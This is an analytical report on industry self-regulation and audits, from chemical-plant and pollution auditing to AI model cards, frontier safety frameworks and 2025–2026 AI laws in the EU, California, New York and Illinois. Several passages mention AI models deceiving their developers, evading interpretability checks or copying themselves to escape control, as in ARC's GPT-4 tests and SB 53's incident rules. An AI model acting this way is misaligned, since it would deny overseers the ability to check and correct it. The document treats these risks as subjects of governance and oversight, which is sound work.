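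In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covered 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they estimated that joining cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by about 69%. Both estimates depend on how they separated the two effects, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

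If both results are right, the same promise changed how companies handled one danger but not the other. The companies' self-interest probably explains much of the difference. An explosion stops production, injures the company's own staff and gets into the news, while routine emissions cost the company little, and anyone they harm may be unable to trace them back to it. An AI lab might similarly fix faults that annoy customers and neglect those that would appear only after a model had spread widely.

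### Adding a third party

The association told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that King and Lenox's findings described an older programme. It had replaced its codes with a single management system and added a security programme with outside verification. It later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He argues that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and on clear, impartial judgement of compliance, often by a third party.

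A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, with goals, people responsible for them and a way to correct mistakes. A plant could meet these requirements and still emit more than its neighbours, so certification alone can't show that Responsible Care had solved the problem King and Lenox found.

Outside auditors also need a reason to be truthful. The Indian state of Gujarat had long required certain factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but when the researchers sent other people to measure again, they found that 59% did.

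For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers combined these changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does show that the way outside auditors are chosen, paid and checked can determine whether their reports are almost useless or quite informative, even with the same factories and instruments.

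### Work that people reorganise to suit the audit

Michael Power, an accounting professor in London, had a broader objection to audits. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described how they had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. According to Mökander's summary, Power saw financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" that exists mainly to produce comfort, even though auditors do look into possible fraud.

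Power starts from the fact that an auditor can rarely judge a lecture or an operation directly, and so checks whether the university or hospital has a system for controlling quality. The system has to leave records that an auditor can check, so lecturers write course aims, keep minutes of meetings and collect feedback forms. This paperwork may remain separate from the work itself, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or it may change the work, if lecturers start to teach whatever produces good records. Power thought audits could fail in either way.

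He also thought that failures rarely discredit auditing. After a scandal, people usually decide that the audit was badly done and demand more auditing. This happened after both McKesson & Robbins and Enron, although the procedures added after McKesson were meant to fix a real gap in the old ones.

Interpretability reviews could change AI development in the way Power feared. If every lab used the same tool to look for signs of deception, developers might start to prefer training methods that gave clean readings. The readings would improve whether or not deception had become rarer.

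Power's critics can accept much of this and still reply that an imperfect check may deter misconduct and give outsiders some information. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested deterrence in 608 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but for the study, some were told before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. The share of spending that went missing was 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

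The audits did not stop all the theft, and in the audited villages more relatives of project officials got jobs on the roads. This partly supports Power, because favouritism in hiring is harder to audit than missing gravel. Even so, the villages received more road for the money. Audits can also inform people without deterring anyone, as the first reports of weak controls under Section 404 did.

Mökander makes a milder case for audits, arguing that regular and open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another. He also warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and creates a false sense of security. Both outcomes seem possible, depending largely on what the auditor can examine. Nobody can sample a university education the way Olken's engineers could dig up the road.

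### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to examine the conditions under which plants that committed to policing themselves then complied better. The US Environmental Protection Agency had offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly and corrected them, much as the sentencing guidelines did for companies that had compliance programmes and reported their own offences.

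Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat or already had a poor compliance record.

Close inspection helped while an explicit threat did not, perhaps because a company that signs up to make a threat go away has what it wanted as soon as it signs. A company that volunteers probably has managers who already care about compliance, and regular inspections help them argue for money and attention against colleagues with other priorities. Inspecting competitors too keeps the company from losing business by behaving well.

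Regulators did not assign plants to these conditions at random, so unmeasured differences between plants may explain some of the pattern. The result for plants with poor records is still a serious problem for relying on self-policing, since those are the plants regulators most need to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. A regulator that stopped inspecting plants as a reward for volunteering could remove one of the conditions that made their promises credible.

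### Signs of a formality

A working check should sometimes find problems. In Gujarat, many auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where honest measurements of so many different factories would be unlikely to cluster. A clean record is harder to interpret without a second measurement, because the product might be good. Planting a known fault can test whether reviewers report what they find. An AI lab could include a model with a hidden flaw among the models its interpretability team reviews, without telling the team which one it is, and count how often the team finds the flaw. Reviews should also find important faults, because a review that regularly reports minor ones can look strict without ever threatening a release.

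The findings should also change what somebody does. This is easier to establish if managers record, before the review, when they plan to release a model and with what restrictions, so that a later reader can compare the plan with what happened. Without such a record, managers can describe almost any final decision as having taken the review into account. The change could be a delay, an extra safeguard or another round of training, and need not be a cancelled release. But a review that has changed nothing over many releases probably has little influence, even if every report was accurate.

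The remaining sign is whether reviewers can examine the primary evidence or only someone else's account of it. The auditors at McKesson & Robbins worked mostly from the conspirators' forgeries. Mökander notes that safety auditors depend on the cooperation of the companies they audit and often struggle to get the evidence they need. He expects intellectual property and privacy law to limit AI auditors in the same way. For an interpretability review, the primary evidence includes the weights of the model the lab will release, the transcripts and the unedited readings. Reviewers who can choose their own transcripts and rerun a test can discover something the lab did not know or did not want to report. If they receive only a summary with selected examples, they can check whether it is consistent but are unlikely to notice what is missing.

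## AI companies take up model documentation and capability tests, 2018–2026

In 2018, people who used a company's AI model usually had no access to its weights and little reliable information about how the developer had tested it. Developers had no agreed set of tests or standard format for reporting them. By 2026, the leading AI companies were publishing long reports with most major models and testing the models for dangerous abilities before release. Companies adopted both practices mostly without being legally required to, and both practices still have gaps.

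### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a "model card", a one- or two-page document on how well the model performs and what it is for. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed the idea partly from electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different conditions.

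The card has nine sections. The first three describe the model, its intended uses and factors that could change its performance, such as a person's skin type or the camera used. The next four cover the metrics, test data, training data and results. The last two cover ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for separate groups, and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a face-analysis model misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned men and 30% of darker-skinned women. If the test set has nine of these men for each of these women, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would think the model fairly accurate.

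"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggested that developers might publish model cards voluntarily because buyers could then compare models and pick a suitable one. The paper did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it mentioned interpretability methods only as a possible extra.

### What companies did after researchers named them

Timnit Gebru, who also worked on model cards, and Joy Buolamwini had found errors much like those in the example in Gender Shades, their study of commercial software that classified faces as male or female. In May 2017 they tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin type. They sent the companies the results that December and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

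Researchers repeated the test in August 2018. The companies had not received the photographs in the meantime, so they could not have trained their software on them.

| Company | Gap between best- and worst-served group, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 | Days from receiving the results to releasing a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 189 |
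| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 |

Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the first study had highlighted. Amazon and Kairos, which that study had not covered, now had higher overall error rates than all three companies it had named, and Amazon's software misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

The speed of the changes, and the group that gained most, suggest that publicity and rivalry caused much of the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Fixing a fault that somebody else had measured did not commit the companies to measuring it again themselves.

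### An audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues, including Mitchell and Gebru, pointed out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outside tests usually come after a product has harmed people. They designed a procedure for a dedicated team of a company's employees to carry out alongside the product's developers before launch, and called it an internal audit in the loose sense.

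One invented example is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the scoping stage, the auditors work out what the booth is for, which of the company's stated principles apply and whom it might harm. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the booth's social impact.

In the mapping stage, they record who is responsible for each part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace for listing the ways a design could fail and how serious each failure would be. The booth might fail to recognise the expressions of customers with autism, or of people whose culture has different expectations about smiling in photographs.

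The auditors then collect documents, including the model card and a datasheet on the training photographs. The datasheet in the example shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to check older faces. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them.

In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors feed the model inputs chosen to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company would probably go ahead with the booth after training it on more varied faces, but it might cancel the other example, software that predicts child abuse. The auditors keep all the documents in a design history file, an idea taken from medical devices, so that someone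 can later reconstruct why the company made its decisions.

Under the procedure, managers decide which products need an audit and how much error is acceptable. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warn that audits could become reputation management.

Companies took up model cards more readily than full audits. A product team can write a card by itself, but an audit lets people outside the team slow the product down and question whether it should exist.

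### The card outlasts its champions at Google

Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later but kept publishing model cards. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. Hugging Face gave developers a card template, a guidebook and a tool for writing cards, which made model cards much easier to adopt.

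Many developers still skipped the model card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counted 55,280 models on the site in July 2022, of which 21,902, or 40%, had a non-empty card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered 32,111 cards and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, even though evaluation was the main point of the original proposal. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 models, and downloads of those models rose moderately. If that holds more widely, cards benefit the models' developers as well as readers.

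More popular work may get better documentation, but the evidence is mixed. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) studied the equivalent cards for datasets on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section complete, compared with 8% of datasets nobody had downloaded. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found no such advantage for popular models, though cards on companies' own sites were fuller than those on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability.

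### Large companies disclose less than they did in 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and companies used the reports to reveal new information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the 2025 edition set stricter criteria for several items and added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. These changes account for some of the fall, but adding companies can't explain why OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Some companies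 also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The 2025 scores are for models such as o3 and Claude 4, so they are a poor guide to what companies disclosed in late 2026.

IBM scored 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand documentation before they buy, which would give these companies a commercial reason to supply it. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that were mostly imitating one another would behave this way.

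### Outside testers get early access to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long system card that focused on the model's risks. Before release, the company gave more than 50 outside experts access to look for dangers. It also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers without human help. ARC concluded from preliminary tests that the versions it was given could not do so effectively.

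The test conditions weakened that conclusion. ARC could not train the model further, which might have revealed more abilities, and it did not test the final version. OpenAI had no written rule about what it would do if ARC found something alarming.

OpenAI disclosed much more about dangers in this card than developers usually had, but it withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Many later reports have done much the same. Wan and colleagues found that companies described a wide range of evaluations but revealed least about how they built their models and what happened after release. Few gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations, and none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the answers would score well without having the ability being tested.

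ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and helped spread such testing to other labs. The team developed the idea that a lab should say in advance which test results would make it stop or add safeguards.

### Anthropic writes the first framework

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy used if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, after the biosafety levels used in laboratories. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires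 us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would encourage rivals to do the same. It takes credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks "within a few months".

The dates partly support this. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework after eight months, in May 2024, four days before a government summit on AI safety in Seoul. But in May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC had already jointly called for developers to test models for extreme risks. Anthropic's example probably hastened the frameworks and influenced their form, but its rivals also had their own staff arguing for something similar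 and a public deadline to meet.

### Summits and shared methods

Governments began asking for written policies in 2023, when Britain requested them from leading companies before its summit at Bletchley Park. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits, but there was no penalty for breaking any of these promises.

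The Paris deadline seems to have prompted action from companies that had been slow to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the days before the summit, but several signatories published nothing in time, and xAI produced only a draft. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had frameworks by early 2026.

Companies new to frameworks needed to know how to design the tests that frameworks depend on. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to develop common methods. Its reports from 2024 and 2025 cover the parts of a framework and ways to assess dangerous capabilities, from automated question sets to controlled trials with people.

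In a controlled trial, testers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 20% succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. This comparison measures what the model adds beyond what people could have done with a search engine.

These reports gave companies a vocabulary for capability tests and saved them work, which was some of what RiskMetrics had done for banks. But the Forum had no counterpart to the Basle Committee's multiplier. Each company still decided for itself how large an effect would be too dangerous, so two labs could run the same trial, get the same result and act differently.

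### Late and missing reports

Labs departed most visibly from their own documentation practices in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for finishing the safety framework it had drafted for the Paris summit, then released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. It published a model card and the finished framework in August.

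Each case shows how easily a company could put a launch ahead of its report. But the reaction suggests that people had come to expect these reports. Journalists quickly noticed the gaps, and 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI argued about which models needed a system card, but did not dispute that a frontier model should have one.

In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied the protections it called AI Safety Level 3, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems handling the model's weights. The company may well have been right that the old standard was too demanding, but JPMorgan Chase's analysts had also had arguments for changing their VaR model while the bank was over its limit.

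### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version no longer implied that the company would stop if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from stricter measures it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

Anthropic explained that its tests had proved much better at showing that a weak model was safe than at showing that a strong one was dangerous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, either, because knowing the answers differs from helping a novice succeed in a laboratory. Trials with people could provide more evidence, but more powerful models were available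 by the time they finished. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but could not use ambiguous results to persuade other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic also thought that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place. According to a RAND report it cited, security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

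Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, describe another argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting any lab's promises. Anthropic's defenders can point to a footnote in the old policy that, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. The footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a rule, but it supports a complaint that Williams and Freund themselves make, that the company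 let people believe the rule was firmer than it was.

They were also concerned that other companies, which had imitated the policy, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they valued two new requirements. One is a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models used only inside the company and explains the decision to proceed. The other is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Anthropic mostly grades itself on both, and outsiders must review a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

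### Where the policy stood in late 2026

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between the first version and the February 2026 rewrite, then four more times in under five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The NIH had revised its DNA guidelines about as often, but it was writing rules for laboratories that depended on its grants, while Anthropic can loosen or tighten its own rules.

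By its own assessment, Anthropic has met at least one of its new goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the company's internal search for ways round its safeguards as completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

On 30 November, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reported that the company had postponed training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A voluntary delay risks a company's competitive position when the leading American labs are only months apart, so it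 is good evidence that Anthropic's concern was serious. It is weaker evidence for the policy, since Amodei did not attribute the delay to a test result that required one.

### Capability tests and the five signs

Leading labs now test most major models, but each lab decides what to test and document. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Outsiders also can't easily count the models that a company uses only internally.

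Written methods and assigned responsibility are much better established. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Funding is less certain. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, which would have protected the work in a year of poor finances.

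Test results have changed the conditions of model releases more clearly than their dates. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 although it was unsure they were needed. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei listed the delay of the company's Mythos model among the costly decisions it had made for safety. Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find another motive for each decision.

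Capability testing has continued despite some important departures. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the first head of its preparedness team, to other work in July 2024 but kept using and revising its Preparedness Framework. This is less surprising than it would be for interpretability, because several labs, METR and government institutes now employ people who can run capability tests.

Outsiders' expectation that labs will publish a framework has grown the most. In 2023, hardly anyone would have complained if a lab had not published one. By early 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had made such frameworks a legal requirement for the largest developers, drawing on those the companies had already written.

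## Lawmakers take up the labs' own practices, 2023–2026

Before any legislature required frontier safety frameworks, New York City tried to make companies submit AI software to audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers hiring software, not frontier models. The law specifies what auditors must calculate, but in practice it lets employers decide whether they need an auditor.

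### Bias audits in New York City

An employer in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that this is the rate at which a tool selects people from one racial or gender category, divided by the rate for the category with the highest rate. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often a warning sign, but the city did not set a minimum ratio.

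The ratio doesn't show whether a tool picks suitable people, and a tool that chose at random would score close to 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes building software to run the required tests and identifies problems with the reliability of the data, the groups the law includes and the ratio itself.

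The larger weakness is the law's scope. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. A company whose recruiters look at a software score alongside each CV can conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider couldn't tell whether the other employers didn't use such tools, had decided that the law didn't cover them, or were breaking it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop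 using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply, and then publish nothing.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation and the Comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

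### Six texts on frontier models and their auditors

Lawmakers mostly used numerical thresholds to define what their frontier AI rules cover, which gives companies less room to exempt themselves. The thresholds are usually based on a company's revenue and the number of arithmetic operations it uses to train a model. The table compares the European rules with five American state laws, two of which regulate auditors instead of labs.

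| Text | Who is covered | What they must write | Who checks | Access to evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Under the Code, a framework and a report on each model | European Commission, usually with outside evaluators under the Code | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
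| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | A framework, a report on each model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General, with no required audit | Public documents with redactions, and confidential summaries for the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same developers | The same framework and model report, plus disclosure statements | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Documents that developers publish or file | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
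| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nearly the same developers | Similar documents | An independent auditor every year from 2028, and the Attorney General | All necessary materials for the auditor, but no explicit right for the state to unredacted reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation as verifiers | Their methods and a yearly report | Government Operations Agency | No new right of access to a lab | Loss of designation |
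| California AB 1405, registry by 2029 | Auditors doing AI audits needed for compliance with state law | Their procedures and a report to each client | Government Operations Agency | No new right of access, but auditors must report gaps | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

### European enforcement from August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, began to apply in August 2025. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, test it adversarially by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found.

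A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into a procedure. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that follows this chapter writes a framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

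The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

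### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In it, lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. They made reporting compulsory because, they say, not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

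A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get round oversight. Another topic is how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself. The developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report.

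Suppose one lab promises in its framework to do an interpretability review of every frontier model and give the results to its board before release. If it skips the review for one model, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. A second lab whose framework never mentions interpretability can skip the review every time without breaking the law. The first lab can drop its promise, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

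With no auditor, the state relies heavily on employees' reports. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities, on reasonable grounds, that their company is breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. An interpretability researcher whose lab had quietly stopped a promised review could report it through either route.

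The law's incident rules could discourage labs from looking for deception in their models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An interpretability review might reveal such deception, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for it. A lab that fears the consequences of a report could therefore prefer not to look, although it would then be more likely to learn about the problem from an accident.

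Lawmakers softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### New York copies California, and Illinois adds an auditor

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". To address this, she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and model reports.

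New York differs mainly in who will enforce the law. The Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, gets broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. Large developers will pay for its new office through fees, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. A regulator with its own staff, income and rule-making power can specify what a good assessment contains after the law has passed. New York's office is therefore more likely to set detailed requirements than California's Attorney General, who can only sue.

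Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same core template with several additions, most importantly a mandatory independent audit. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) sets out the penalties.

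Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from disclosure to verification. Earlier laws relied on what developers wrote about themselves, which Illinois will have an outside auditor check. The auditor must be independent and experienced, follow the developer's security rules and be given access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Such access could be much better than relying on a company's answers to questions, which is mostly what METR had to do when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage.

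What counts as necessary will probably depend on what the lab has promised. An auditor checking a promised interpretability review would need to see the readings and perhaps rerun some of the tests on the model's weights. If the framework doesn't promise such a review, the lab could argue that the auditor has no reason to see the weights.

The state may also learn less than the auditor does. DLA Piper notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The redactions can protect real secrets, such as a weakness that thieves could use to steal a model, but a regulator who can't read the redacted passages has to trust the developer's judgement about what to hide.

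### California prepares auditors that labs need not hire

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria and procedures for designating them, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

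*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A verifier may charge the lab it assesses market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. That rule would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who underreported their pollution. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result can still expect to lose next year's contract after an unfavourable report.

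The law expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier. An earlier draft counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, but the final text covers only audits needed for compliance with state law. Labs may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Judges will have to avoid treating the existence of an audit as proof of care, a mistake some made with employers' grievance procedures.

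AB 1405 sets up a public registry, and from January 2029 anyone carrying out an AI audit needed for compliance with California law must register first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and bars firms from assigning anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after an audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

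One provision, which suits interpretability reviews particularly well, requires the auditor's report to disclose material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available, and anything in the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. An auditor who was supposed to check for hidden deception but couldn't see the model's activations would have to say so in the report. However, under the law the auditor only has to give the report to the client, so the public might never learn of the gap.

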